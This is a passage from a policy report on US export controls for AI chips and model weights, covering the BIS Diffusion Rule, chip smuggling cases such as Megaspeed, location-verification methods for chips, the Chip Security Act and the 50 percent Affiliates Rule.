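BIS said the quota would let companies develop any model "short of the frontier". That depended on how companies distributed the chips. If a large training job ran H100s at 40 percent of their top speed for 16-bit arithmetic, as it might, 49,900 of them in one cluster would need about two months to perform 10^26 operations, the level at which BIS's controls on models started. A single national project could therefore have trained a model at that level, although by 2027 the leading developers would probably have moved well beyond it.

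BIS also tried to stop sellers from reserving quota for orders they didn't have. Each application had to include a purchase order, and licences would generally last one year instead of four.

Small orders could avoid the quota under another licence exception, which let a buyer outside the embargoed countries receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, which reproduces the regulatory text, BIS counted each purchase towards the ultimate parent company's limit, so a group could not multiply its allowance by creating subsidiaries. Sellers also had to ship directly to the buyer, not through a distributor, and send BIS the buyer's signed statement that it was within the limit. BIS would therefore have learned the names of buyers that had never appeared in its records, without a licence application.

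### Limits based on where a company was headquartered

The quotas were too small for the largest cloud companies, which were planning data centres with tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. BIS split its Data Center Validated End User programme into two authorisations for these companies. Companies based in partner countries could apply for a universal authorisation, which covered data centres in any non-embargoed country. Other companies outside the embargoed countries could apply for a national authorisation, which covered a single country and required an arrangement between that country's government and the United States.

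| Company's headquarters | Authorisation | Limit on its AI computing power |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Universal | At most 50 percent outside the United States, 25 percent outside the partner countries, and 7 percent in any one country outside them |
| Japan | Universal | At most 25 percent outside the partner countries, and 7 percent in any one country outside them |
| Malaysia | National | In each approved country, 633 million TPP in early 2025 (about 40,000 H100s), rising to 5,064 million in 2027 (about 320,000) |
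| China | None | Presumption of denial for each licence |

An American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s would have to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could put up to 250,000 in quota countries, including no more than 70,000 in Malaysia. That is more than Malaysia's whole quota, but chips under these authorisations did not count towards it. An American company with 100,000 H100s could install only 7,000 in Malaysia. The percentage limits thus favoured companies that were already large, and let a company expand abroad only if it also expanded at home or in partner countries.

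BIS set the limits for national authorisations to lag about twelve months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. An approved Malaysian company could become a major cloud provider, but if BIS's forecast was right, it would stay behind the leading American developers.

The twice-yearly reports on chips remained, but only companies with a national authorisation had to list their current customers. These companies also had to explain how they could show that chips had not left the country, for example by measuring how long signals took to travel to nearby secure servers. A chip moved to Shenzhen could not reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur as quickly as a chip still in Kuala Lumpur.

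BIS considered who owned these companies as well as where they were headquartered. An approved company had to report ownership stakes held by companies based in China, except for very small holdings in publicly traded firms. It also had to be free of Chinese "ownership, control, or influence", a broader standard than a 50 percent ownership rule.

### Controls on model weights

A trained AI model consists largely of its *weights*, the numerical values it learns during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model and remove the safeguards its developer added. The weights are easy to copy, so BIS feared that a single theft could spread a model around the world. It therefore created a new category on the control list, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced models.

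The category covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations, which Perkins Coie estimated was about twice the computing power used to train the most advanced models at the time. BIS used computing power as a rough measure of what a model could do. It exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download. It also exempted closed models trained with less computing power than a developer would need to match the best open model, since a thief would have little reason to steal them. As open models improved, the control would have covered fewer closed ones.

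Weights could also fall under US jurisdiction because of the chips used to train them. If a French company trained a closed model above the threshold on H100s in France, the model's weights would be subject to the EAR. By default, BIS would refuse licences to send such weights to companies based outside the partner countries. Companies based in partner countries could store them in a quota country without a licence if the data centre met strict security standards.

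The rule placed no new restriction on ordinary use of these models. A person in Malaysia could still send questions to an American model over the internet without receiving its weights.

Renting chips to train a model was different, because the customer normally takes the weights after training. BIS added a red flag for cloud providers that help train a 4E091 model for a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is outside the partner countries. If the American subsidiary of a Malaysian group rented chips in Virginia, the rental would not be an export, but sending the finished weights to Kuala Lumpur would be. BIS warned that the provider might then have aided a violation, and told providers to ask whether the customer planned to export the model. In 2009, by contrast, BIS had told a cloud provider that it did not need to ask about customers' nationality.

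The Commerce Department went further in June 2026, when it required a licence for foreign nationals to use Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models made by the American company Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) dates the controls to 12 June. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access resumed the next day. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* report that Commerce relied on an ECRA power over emerging technologies and a BIS rule on foreign military intelligence. Both question whether using a model over the internet counts as an export.

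### How TSMC's chips reached Huawei

While BIS was preparing quotas for finished chips, it learned of a large leak at an earlier stage of production. In 2024 the analysis firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chip and found a processor die made by TSMC, which had needed a US licence to make chips for Huawei since 2020. The die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that was not then on the Entity List. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo in October 2024. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei.

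The Washington think tank CSIS, citing unnamed government sources, reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies and that Huawei had all of them. Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 910C, combines two dies, so two million would be enough for a million chips. Industry sources told CSIS that a quarter failed in assembly, which would leave about 750,000. The computing power of two million dies exceeds the quotas of a dozen countries.

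A contract chipmaker, or foundry, makes chips from its customers' designs. It may never see the finished product, because another company often cuts up the silicon, adds memory and packages the parts. The foundry therefore relies partly on the designer to say how powerful the chip will be and which export category it belongs to. A designer working for Huawei had a strong incentive to misstate both. BIS's red flag of October 2023 did not solve the problem, because it applied only if the foundry also had reason to know about the memory.

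In a rule published on 16 January 2025, BIS reversed the burden of proof. Foundries now had to presume that any processor made at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors, was a 3A090.a chip for data centres. They could overcome this presumption in three ways:

1. BIS had approved or authorised the designer.
2. The foundry packaged the chip itself outside the embargoed countries and confirmed that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors.
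3. A packaging company approved by BIS confirmed the transistor count.

The 30 billion limit would rise in later years for chips without high-bandwidth memory. A Chinese company could still order a phone processor from TSMC, for example, if an approved packaging company confirmed that the chip was below the limit. BIS also put Sophgo on the Entity List in January.

Perkins Coie explains that "authorized" designers could be in Taiwan or certain allied countries, as long as neither they nor their ultimate parent was headquartered in an embargoed country. They had to apply for full approval by April 2026 or risk losing this status. A front company in Taiwan with a convincing local owner might therefore have passed as an authorised designer for a time. But BIS required reports on these designers' orders, which gave officials a chance to notice a new company ordering an unusually large chip. The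 presumption would have worked better against Sophgo's order, because Sophgo is based in China and could not have used the exemption for authorised designers.

The foundry rule directly addressed the weakness that the Sophgo case exposed. The country quotas would not have done so, because they counted finished chips and Huawei got these dies at an earlier stage.

### The dispute over the quotas

American technology companies criticised the Diffusion Rule before and after BIS published it. National Law Review notes that many in the industry had warned BIS the rule would harm US companies. Nvidia complained that the government had drafted it in secret, and said it would weaken American competitiveness and restrict technology already common in ordinary computers. Oracle, which was expanding its cloud business in Malaysia, said the rule would give Chinese competitors much of the world market.

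Microsoft took a narrower position. In February 2025 it asked the new administration to drop the quantity limits on quota countries but keep the security standards. The company feared that customers in countries such as Poland and Switzerland would turn to Chinese suppliers if they could not count on getting enough American chips.

The European Commission objected that the rule divided the European Union. Ten of the 27 members were partner countries and the other 17 had quotas, although goods move freely within the EU's single market. Poland, a NATO ally, was among the 17 and had the same basic quota as countries with no defence ties to the United States. The Commission also argued that it was in America's interest for Europe to buy its chips without limits.

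The rule's defenders thought its security benefits justified the restrictions. Gina Raimondo, Biden's Commerce Secretary, said the rule was "designed to safeguard the most advanced AI technology" and keep it from adversaries, in remarks quoted in Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). BIS argued that every shipment abroad, even to an ally, carried some risk of theft or diversion, and that a worldwide licence requirement let it attach conditions. Anthropic supported the rule in April 2025 but asked for changes, including a lower limit on purchases without a licence, to make smuggling harder. Its interests differed from Nvidia's because it buys computing power and competes with Chinese AI developers.

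The claim that buyers would switch to China was weak in the short term. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the new head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and sell most or all of them in China. Even all 200,000 would fill the quotas of about four countries by number of chips, and fewer by computing power. If Huawei also depended on dies from TSMC, it could supply even less to the rest of the world.

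The objection is stronger over a longer period. BIS had set no quotas beyond 2027, but a government planning data centres and power stations needs to know what it can buy over the next decade. A country that expected a shortage of American chips had a reason to help Chinese suppliers grow, even if they had little to sell at first. The rule also ranked countries publicly, so Swiss and Indian officials could see that Washington trusted them less than it trusted Spain.

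### An announcement instead of a repeal

On 13 May 2025, two days before sellers had to comply, BIS announced it was rescinding the Diffusion Rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule and promised both a formal notice and a replacement. BIS said the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and damaged relations with the dozens of countries it placed in a second tier. The foundry rule stayed in force. BIS also published a statement the same day about training AI models for Chinese companies.

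The timing also suited the administration's trade policy. President Trump was beginning a visit to the Gulf, and Reuters reported that week that the United States had preliminarily agreed to let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. That annual total was ten times the number of H100-class chips the quota allowed over three years.

But the announcement did not change the text of the regulations. BIS could have repealed the rule at once, without first inviting comments. More than a year later, in June 2026, Mayer Brown described the rule as subject to a "non-enforcement policy", while Harvard Law Review treated it as already rescinded.

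The difference mattered because the Diffusion Rule had replaced older provisions as well as adding new ones. Since 2023 the headquarters test had covered both the most powerful chips and the less powerful ones in 3A090.b. The text reproduced by AGORA limits one of the test's main clauses to the less powerful chips, because the new worldwide requirement already covered the others. Anyone who ignored the worldwide requirement would therefore have trouble finding a clear rule against selling H100s to a Beijing group's Malaysian subsidiary. BIS plainly did not intend to allow such sales, but a careful seller had to rely on the agency's intentions as well as its published text.

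The foundry rule had a similar problem. According to Perkins Coie, it added conditions to two licence exceptions the Diffusion Rule had created three days earlier. A company that relied on one of those exceptions was using part of a rule BIS had said it would not enforce. Companies also had to decide whether to spend money meeting the security standards for an authorisation that might never exist.

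The foundry rule gave BIS reports on certain designers' chip orders and a chance to vet designers and packaging companies. But because BIS never enforced the worldwide licence requirement, it still could not routinely see how many AI chips local companies in countries such as Malaysia bought, where the chips went after delivery, or which Chinese groups rented them.

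## Chips shipped to China in spite of the controls, 2022 to 2026

Some of the chips that BIS could not track after delivery ended up in China, but nobody has a reliable count. Estimates of smuggling normally cover chips physically moved to China without the required licence. They leave out the A800s and H20s that Nvidia sold legally and the chips that Chinese companies rented abroad.

### How many chips

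Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made the best-known estimate of this smuggling in a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. If those were all H100s, the median would be nearly three times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed Poland over three years. They worked from public evidence and had to make assumptions about unreported smuggling, so the median is a rough guess at the scale of the trade.

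In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China in three months. It relied on sales contracts, company filings and people who knew about the deals. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) cites the figure as a sign that the controls govern sales without checking where chips end up.

The two estimates can be roughly compared. If each chip cost $30,000 to $60,000, including its share of the server, $1 billion would buy about 17,000 to 33,000 chips. At that quarterly rate, smugglers would bring in 67,000 to 133,000 a year, which is below the CNAS median for 2024 but well within its range. The three months may not have been typical, though, and some of the contracts may have fallen through. The real total could also be higher, because reporters can't count deals whose papers they never saw.

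The government has given only a vague figure. In a joint statement on 16 November 2026, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said that prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations under the Trump administration, over the alleged smuggling of "billions of dollars' worth" of semiconductors. The figure covers only the cases investigators found and includes sales the government still had to prove. Still, it suggests that the Financial Times figure is not far too high.

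### The criminal cases

In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers from Dell and Super Micro, two American manufacturers. The men allegedly misled the suppliers about who would use the servers, which went on to Malaysia. Singapore's law minister, K. Shanmugam, said investigators did not know whether Malaysia was the final destination. According to Fortune (2025), he said police had acted on an anonymous tip, not at another country's request, and that the case was not directly tied to US export controls. The broadcaster CNA, but not Shanmugam, linked the case to inquiries into how the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek got its chips.

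In August 2025 federal prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two Chinese nationals living in California with shipping Nvidia chips to China through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. According to Rajaraman and colleagues, the alleged exports began in October 2022, the month the chip controls took effect, and continued until July 2025.

The same paper describes a larger case from California. On 1 October 2026 officers arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a server business. The indictment alleges that more than $300 million worth of servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore, with false paperwork about who would use them. The servers allegedly contained A100s and H100s, as well as RTX 4090s and 5090s, which are gaming cards powerful enough for the controls to cover.

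In 2026, prosecutors also charged three men linked to Super Micro, including an executive and another senior employee, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the accused had allegedly already shipped the servers to China and put non-working copies in the declared location for inspectors to find. This allegation matters for any plan based on inspections.

These details come from charges rather than verdicts. Rajaraman and colleagues note that in the two California cases, investigators reconstructed the alleged shipments from transport and payment records months or years later. Earthmade's owner and the two Los Angeles defendants are accused of moving goods first handled by an exporter in the United States, where American investigators can obtain records fairly easily. Their work is harder when the important sales take place abroad.

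### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, has faced the most scrutiny of any foreign buyer, but it is still unclear whether the company broke the law. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) found no reports of charges against it as of 11 November 2026.

World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reproduces an October 2025 New York Times investigation into the origins of Megaspeed. The company split from 7Road, a Chinese gaming company with state-backed investors, in 2023 and soon bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips for data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary in October 2025, the Republican senator Tom Cotton instead described 7Road as a cloud company owned by the Chinese government, but he did not otherwise dispute the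 newspaper's account (Cotton 2025).

The split matters because, under the headquarters test, H100 shipments to Megaspeed in Malaysia needed a licence only if its ultimate parent was still based in China. As with Huawei's sale of Honor, an official could not tell from shipping papers whether the split was real.

Most of the chips came through Aivres Systems, the California-based subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server maker that BIS had put on the Entity List in 2023. Under the "legally distinct" standard, Inspur's listing did not by itself stop Aivres from buying Nvidia chips in the United States and selling servers to Megaspeed.

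Reuters later obtained internal Megaspeed records covering 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion. That figure overstates what Megaspeed spent because it includes deposits, loans and overlapping entries. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) lists the largest approvals. The table shows the main server orders that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary placed with Aivres. The last column assumes eight chips in each H100 or H200 server and 72 in each GB300 system, which fits the prices.

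| Order | Value | Approximate number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2,362 servers with H100s | $578 million | 18,900 |
| 1,088 servers with H100s | $265 million | 8,700 |
| 2,248 servers with H200s | $547 million | 18,000 |
| 818 servers with H200s | $199 million | 6,500 |
| 249 systems with GB300s | $804 million | 17,900 |

If Aivres delivered everything, Megaspeed received about 70,000 chips, equal to half the CNAS median estimate for all smuggling in 2024. The two figures cover different periods, but an estimate of smuggling could change a great deal depending on how Megaspeed's chips are counted.

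The biggest customer in the records is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Two entries from March 2025 record refundable deposits of $2.12 billion and $1.52 billion for more than a thousand systems. In another entry, Apex agreed to pay $445 million to use 2,248 "computing modules". Megaspeed ordered 2,248 H200 servers from Aivres, so the modules were probably those servers.

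AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) carries the main Reuters report, with the total in the headline converted to Singapore dollars. The agreements with Apex were for computing power in data centres abroad, which Chinese companies could often rent lawfully at the time. Reuters found no evidence in the records that hardware had reached China. It also could not determine who had used the computing power, which orders Aivres had filled, or whether the sellers had obtained any US licences they needed.

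More invoices would not necessarily settle the matter. Suppose Aivres sells a thousand servers to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. The evidence might look like this in two different cases:

| Evidence | Megaspeed keeps the servers in Malaysia and rents them out | Someone later moves the servers to China |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's invoice | Sale to the Malaysian subsidiary | The same |
| Export and import records | Delivery to Malaysia | The same |
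| Payment from a Chinese customer | Advance payment for computing power | Possibly the same description |
| Physical inspection | Working servers on site | Missing servers, or copies in their place |

Only the inspection reliably distinguishes the two cases. A customs record of the second journey would help, but a smuggler would try to avoid creating one.

### The inquiries into Megaspeed

Commerce opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024, according to its joint statement with Justice. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list. That month BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed's premises in Singapore and interviewed its chief executive. The departments have not disclosed the findings. Justice then took the lead in a criminal investigation, and EconoTimes reports that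 Commerce paused its inquiry at Justice's request.

Megaspeed's GB300 order with Aivres dates from July 2025, a month after the inspection and Nvidia's decision to stop selling to the company. If the order went through, Megaspeed could still get Nvidia's newest hardware from a server maker. BIS could have warned suppliers earlier by listing Megaspeed or by sending the suppliers "is informed" letters, though a public listing might also have alerted people under investigation.

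By October 2025, Singapore's police were looking into possible breaches of local law (*Nvidia supplier Megaspeed under U.S. scrutiny for China ties*, 2025). Malaysia's trade ministry said it had seen no clear evidence of violations, according to Crypto News Navigator. The American and Singaporean investigations were still under way on 24 November 2026, according to *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026).

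BIS had added Megaspeed to the Entity List the day before (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*), 17 months after the inspection. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) explains that the rule covered seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, including Apex, and set a presumption of denial for every item subject to the EAR. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say any had taken place, which the Entity List's low standard of proof allows. Alibaba disputed the listing of Apex and said it had never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions.

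Four days later, Bloomberg reported that some of Nvidia's Blackwell chips were in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, who is not related to Nvidia's Jensen Huang. According to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), the equipment included a GB300 rack, one of Nvidia's most powerful products. A Chinese company called Shuoyao had pledged the rack as security for a $14 million loan. *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) adds that Bloomberg had traced the rack to Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, and that Shuoyao described its ties to Megaspeed as ordinary business.

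The rack is good evidence that Blackwell hardware reached China, but much weaker evidence against Megaspeed, because the company's GB300 order in the Reuters records was with Aivres, not Gigabyte. To link the rack to Megaspeed, investigators would need to show who bought it from Gigabyte and where it went next.

### What Nvidia has said

When the New York Times published its investigation in October 2025, Nvidia defended Megaspeed as a legitimate business and denied that it had ties to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. By the government's account, however, Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed four months earlier. If Nvidia stopped only as a precaution while it waited for the facts, it still expressed more confidence in Megaspeed publicly than it had shown in its sales decisions.

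On 3 December 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee about chip smuggling. "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first acknowledgement that smugglers had taken Nvidia's advanced chips to China. He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026).

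Huang (2026) was more careful in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*. He said he believed that Nvidia had not sold, and would not sell, restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them to China. He also said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips. These statements are about belief, but the EAR defines "knowledge" more broadly, so the investigations may depend on which red flags Nvidia's staff saw and what they did about them.

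Huang said Nvidia had created the post of chief compliance officer and set up a board committee on export controls. It had also released software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. But he argued that no company could stop smuggling alone and that industry needed to work with the government.

Senators were also concerned about chips that never went to China. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, described both smuggling and remote access as ways to "evade or outright violate" the controls. A smuggling case needs proof that someone moved a chip, but remote access needs different evidence because the chip may never have left its approved data centre.

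### Why BIS missed the shipments

Public sales figures can be misleading about where chips are. According to Fortune (2025), Nvidia's revenue from Singapore rose from $2.3 billion in its 2023 financial year to $23.7 billion in the year to January 2025, a suspicious-looking increase for a city-state with limited room for data centres. Nvidia counted this revenue by the customer's billing address, and said in its annual report that many companies use Singapore to handle their invoices centrally. Shipments to Singapore made up less than 2 percent of Nvidia's total revenue, or about $2.6 billion at most, so customers billed there must have received at least $21 billion worth of products somewhere else.

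Most of this trade may have been ordinary. For example, an American company can pay through its Singapore office for servers delivered to Japan. Export filings record the delivery address, so BIS had better information than investors reading Nvidia's accounts. But a smuggler can give a real delivery address in Malaysia and move the servers afterwards, which the filing would not show.

Resale abroad adds to the problem because it produces no new US export filing. Suppliers have tried to track the hardware themselves. According to Fortune, The Information reported in December 2024 that Nvidia had asked Dell and Super Micro to check whether customers in South-East Asia still had the servers they had bought. Such checks can uncover missing hardware, but suppliers have mixed incentives because finding a problem may lose them a large customer.

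BIS has very few staff abroad to do its own checks. CNAS reported that a single export control officer covered all of South-East Asia and Australasia, and BIS had only one in Beijing in 2022. These officers deal with all kinds of controlled goods, not just AI chips. They depend on help from local authorities, as BIS did when it inspected Megaspeed in Singapore.

BIS also has a small budget. Avellar and Grunewald report that the Trump administration requested $450 million for the agency in the 2027 financial year, and they doubt that even this would be enough. Megaspeed's GB300 order alone was worth $804 million. According to the joint statement, penalties in export control cases were 18 times higher than under the Biden administration. Larger fines may deter some companies, but they do not help BIS detect missing servers.

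The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since extended its licence requirements, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries where it sees a higher risk of diversion. BIS should learn more about the first buyer from those licences, but someone still has to check what happens to the chips after delivery.

### Inspections and other checks

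Avellar and Grunewald compare several ways to check that chips are still where they should be. They think BIS, exporters or independent auditors could introduce all of them in about a year.

| Method | Their rating of its effectiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trace chips through shipping documents | Low | Companies can forge papers or hide who owns them |
| Visit the data centre | High | Visits are expensive and need the operator's cooperation |
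| Inspect the data centre by live video | Medium | Operators could stage or fake the pictures |
| Ask a buyer at short notice to return randomly chosen chips | High | Nobody uses this method for export controls yet |
| Measure how long a chip takes to answer a signal | High | It reveals little while chips are in transit or storage |

Inspectors can detect missing servers by checking a random sample. If a tenth of the servers at a site are missing, inspectors who check 30 at random have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96). But they need an accurate list of what should be there, and BIS does not generally require data centres to keep one. The Super Micro allegations suggest that inspectors would also need to test the servers as well as count them.

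Timing signals, which the Diffusion Rule had already suggested for some data centres, could provide a cheaper first check. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key so that another machine can't answer for it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the time taken gives a limit on the chip's distance:

**maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2**

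If a chip replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, it is no more than 1,000 kilometres away, so it cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,500 kilometres away. A slow reply is weaker evidence of a chip's location, because a busy network can also delay replies from a chip that is where its owner says it is.

The main technical difficulty is deciding how much delay to allow in a chip's reply. Rejecting every slow reply will lead to false accusations against honest customers, but every extra millisecond allowed adds about 100 kilometres to the distance at which a smuggled chip could pass. Rajaraman and colleagues simulated the problem for chips that reply over a mobile network. With an ordinary 5G connection, the verifier had to allow about 39 milliseconds for normal variation, equal to 3,900 kilometres, which would be too much to tell a chip in Kuala Lumpur from one in Shenzhen.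 A faster type of 5G connection reduced the allowance to 2.6 milliseconds, or 260 kilometres.

The proposed design would build the radio into the same package as the chip, keeping the data centre's own computers out of the process. The chip would need regular permission to keep working, and would stop if it failed a check. Since about one honest reply in a thousand would be too slow, the chip could resume after passing the next check, and officials would become suspicious only after nine failures in a thousand. The design is promising, but it has been tested only in simulations, with one chip connected to each base station. It would also require new hardware, so it could not help with chips already in use.

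Software can reach existing chips much sooner. Rajaraman and colleagues see a weakness in Nvidia's fleet-management service because it is optional and runs under the data centre operator's control. A smuggler could remove it. It may still help honest operators notice theft, and a customer's refusal to install it might give a supplier a reason to ask questions.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make checks of this kind compulsory. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Under that version, the Commerce Secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips going abroad within a year of the bill's enactment. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks for illegal diversion, as far as practicable, using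 techniques feasible at enactment.

The bill defines the term to include software, hardware and periodic inspections of the buyer's premises, not only a device inside the chip. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, statements from companies and location signals among the options. Commerce would choose between them, and its choice would largely determine how well the law worked, because a signed statement from a smuggler is very weak evidence.

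The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The objection is somewhat persuasive for the more ambitious designs, such as the 5G system, but much less so for inspections, which BIS already carries out.

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could build the mechanism the bill called for. They had not put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about it. Foster has an interest in showing that his bill is practical, and his account does not address what the mechanism would cost or how hard it would be to defeat.

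In August 2025, Nvidia raised a different objection to building "kill switches" and secret access into chips, warning that hackers could exploit them and that customers would lose trust in American technology. Unlike a simple location check, the 5G design does need to switch chips off, and a foreign government might reasonably hesitate to run its hospitals on chips that need continuing permission from a verifier linked to the United States.

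Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal background, worries instead that the bill is too weak. She argues that "periodic" inspections could give smugglers time to prepare and that a one-year deadline is too long. The first point is a good one, especially given the Super Micro case, but Commerce could address it by ordering surprise visits, which the word "periodic" does not rule out.

The bill's prospects improved sharply in December 2026. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported on 3 December that Scott had backed adding a group of chip export bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Negotiators released the defence bill's text on 8 December, and it included the Chip Security Act and two other bills on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip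 Security and Match Acts* (2026). Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) said on 9 December that the text still had to go through the House Rules Committee and final votes in both chambers. Bloomberg expected Congress to pass it within days.

If the Act becomes law and Commerce chooses a strong mechanism, BIS could check whether a chip had left its approved location instead of waiting for an informant or leaked contracts. But the chip's location would not show who was renting it.

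## September 2025 to December 2026: the 50 percent ownership rule and its suspension

On 2 March 2023 BIS added Inspur Group, one of the world's largest server makers, to the Entity List. BIS's *Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List* (2023) covered 37 organisations but not Inspur's main subsidiaries. Under the "legally distinct" standard, American companies could keep selling to those subsidiaries without a licence. BIS listed six of them two years later. In September 2025 it adopted the Affiliates Rule, which automatically restricted foreign companies at least half owned by listed parties. The Trump administration suspended the rule after six weeks as part of a trade deal with China.

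### Inspur's subsidiaries

Inspur's best-known subsidiary was Inspur Electronic Information Industry, which trades on the Shenzhen stock exchange and had sales of nearly $10 billion in 2021. After Inspur was added to the Entity List in 2023, Freifeld and Nellis reported for Reuters that the restrictions did not automatically apply to the subsidiary, and that chip suppliers were trying to work out whether they had to stop selling to it.

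Officials knew about the gap. The Taipei Times (2023) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that revised rules might take several weeks and that suppliers such as Nvidia and Cisco could deal with Inspur's affiliates without permission until then. Inspur directly held shares in about 30 companies, some of which owned dozens more, and its joint venture with Cisco was owned through three layers of other companies.

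BIS finally listed Inspur Electronic Information and five other subsidiaries on 25 March 2025. BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) says they were listed for helping to develop supercomputers for military use. In *US adds Chinese entities to export restrictions list, including Inspur units* (2025), Reuters said it could not immediately establish whether American companies had kept supplying them. BIS would not have known from licence applications either, since most such sales needed no licence.

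The new entry for Inspur Electronic Information contains eight aliases and 19 addresses. Three of the addresses are number 1036 on "Inspur Road", "Wave Road" and "Langchao Road" in Jinan. These are probably the same place, because Langchao is Inspur's Chinese name and can be translated as "wave". A seller who checks customers by comparing names and addresses with the list could easily miss a variation that BIS had not listed.

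### What the Affiliates Rule requires

The Affiliates Rule took effect on 29 September 2025. As the Federal Register (2025) sets out, it restricts any foreign company if listed parties together own at least 50 percent of it, directly or through other companies. Owners count if they are on one of these lists:

- the Entity List
- the Military End-User List
- the Treasury's list of blocked persons, if the Treasury blocked them under certain sanctions programmes

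BIS left out its Unverified List because a failed check on one company is little evidence about its subsidiaries. It also left out denial orders, which already have a procedure for adding related companies. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) notes that the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies does not count either. The rule counts owners blocked under only some sanctions programmes, so it can miss a company that the Treasury treats as blocked. For example, it would miss a company owned 30 percent by a person blocked under a programme that counts and 30 percent by a person blocked under one that doesn't.

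BIS borrowed the threshold from the Treasury, partly because many exporters already used it to comply with sanctions. BIS was concerned more with the risk that a subsidiary might pass goods to its listed owner than with property, which was the Treasury's main concern.

The Affiliates Rule also made each Entity List entry apply in every foreign country, so it covered a listed company's branches abroad. Most entries had previously applied only in the country they named. A listed Chinese company's sales office in Malaysia could therefore buy goods without the entry's restrictions, unless BIS had listed the office too or the goods were meant for the company in China.

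If a company has several listed owners, it is subject to the strictest terms that apply to any of them. Suppose one owner needs a licence for everything subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial, while the other needs a licence only for items on the Commerce Control List, with case-by-case review. Their joint subsidiary is subject to the first owner's terms, even if that owner holds only 15 percent and the other holds 35 percent.

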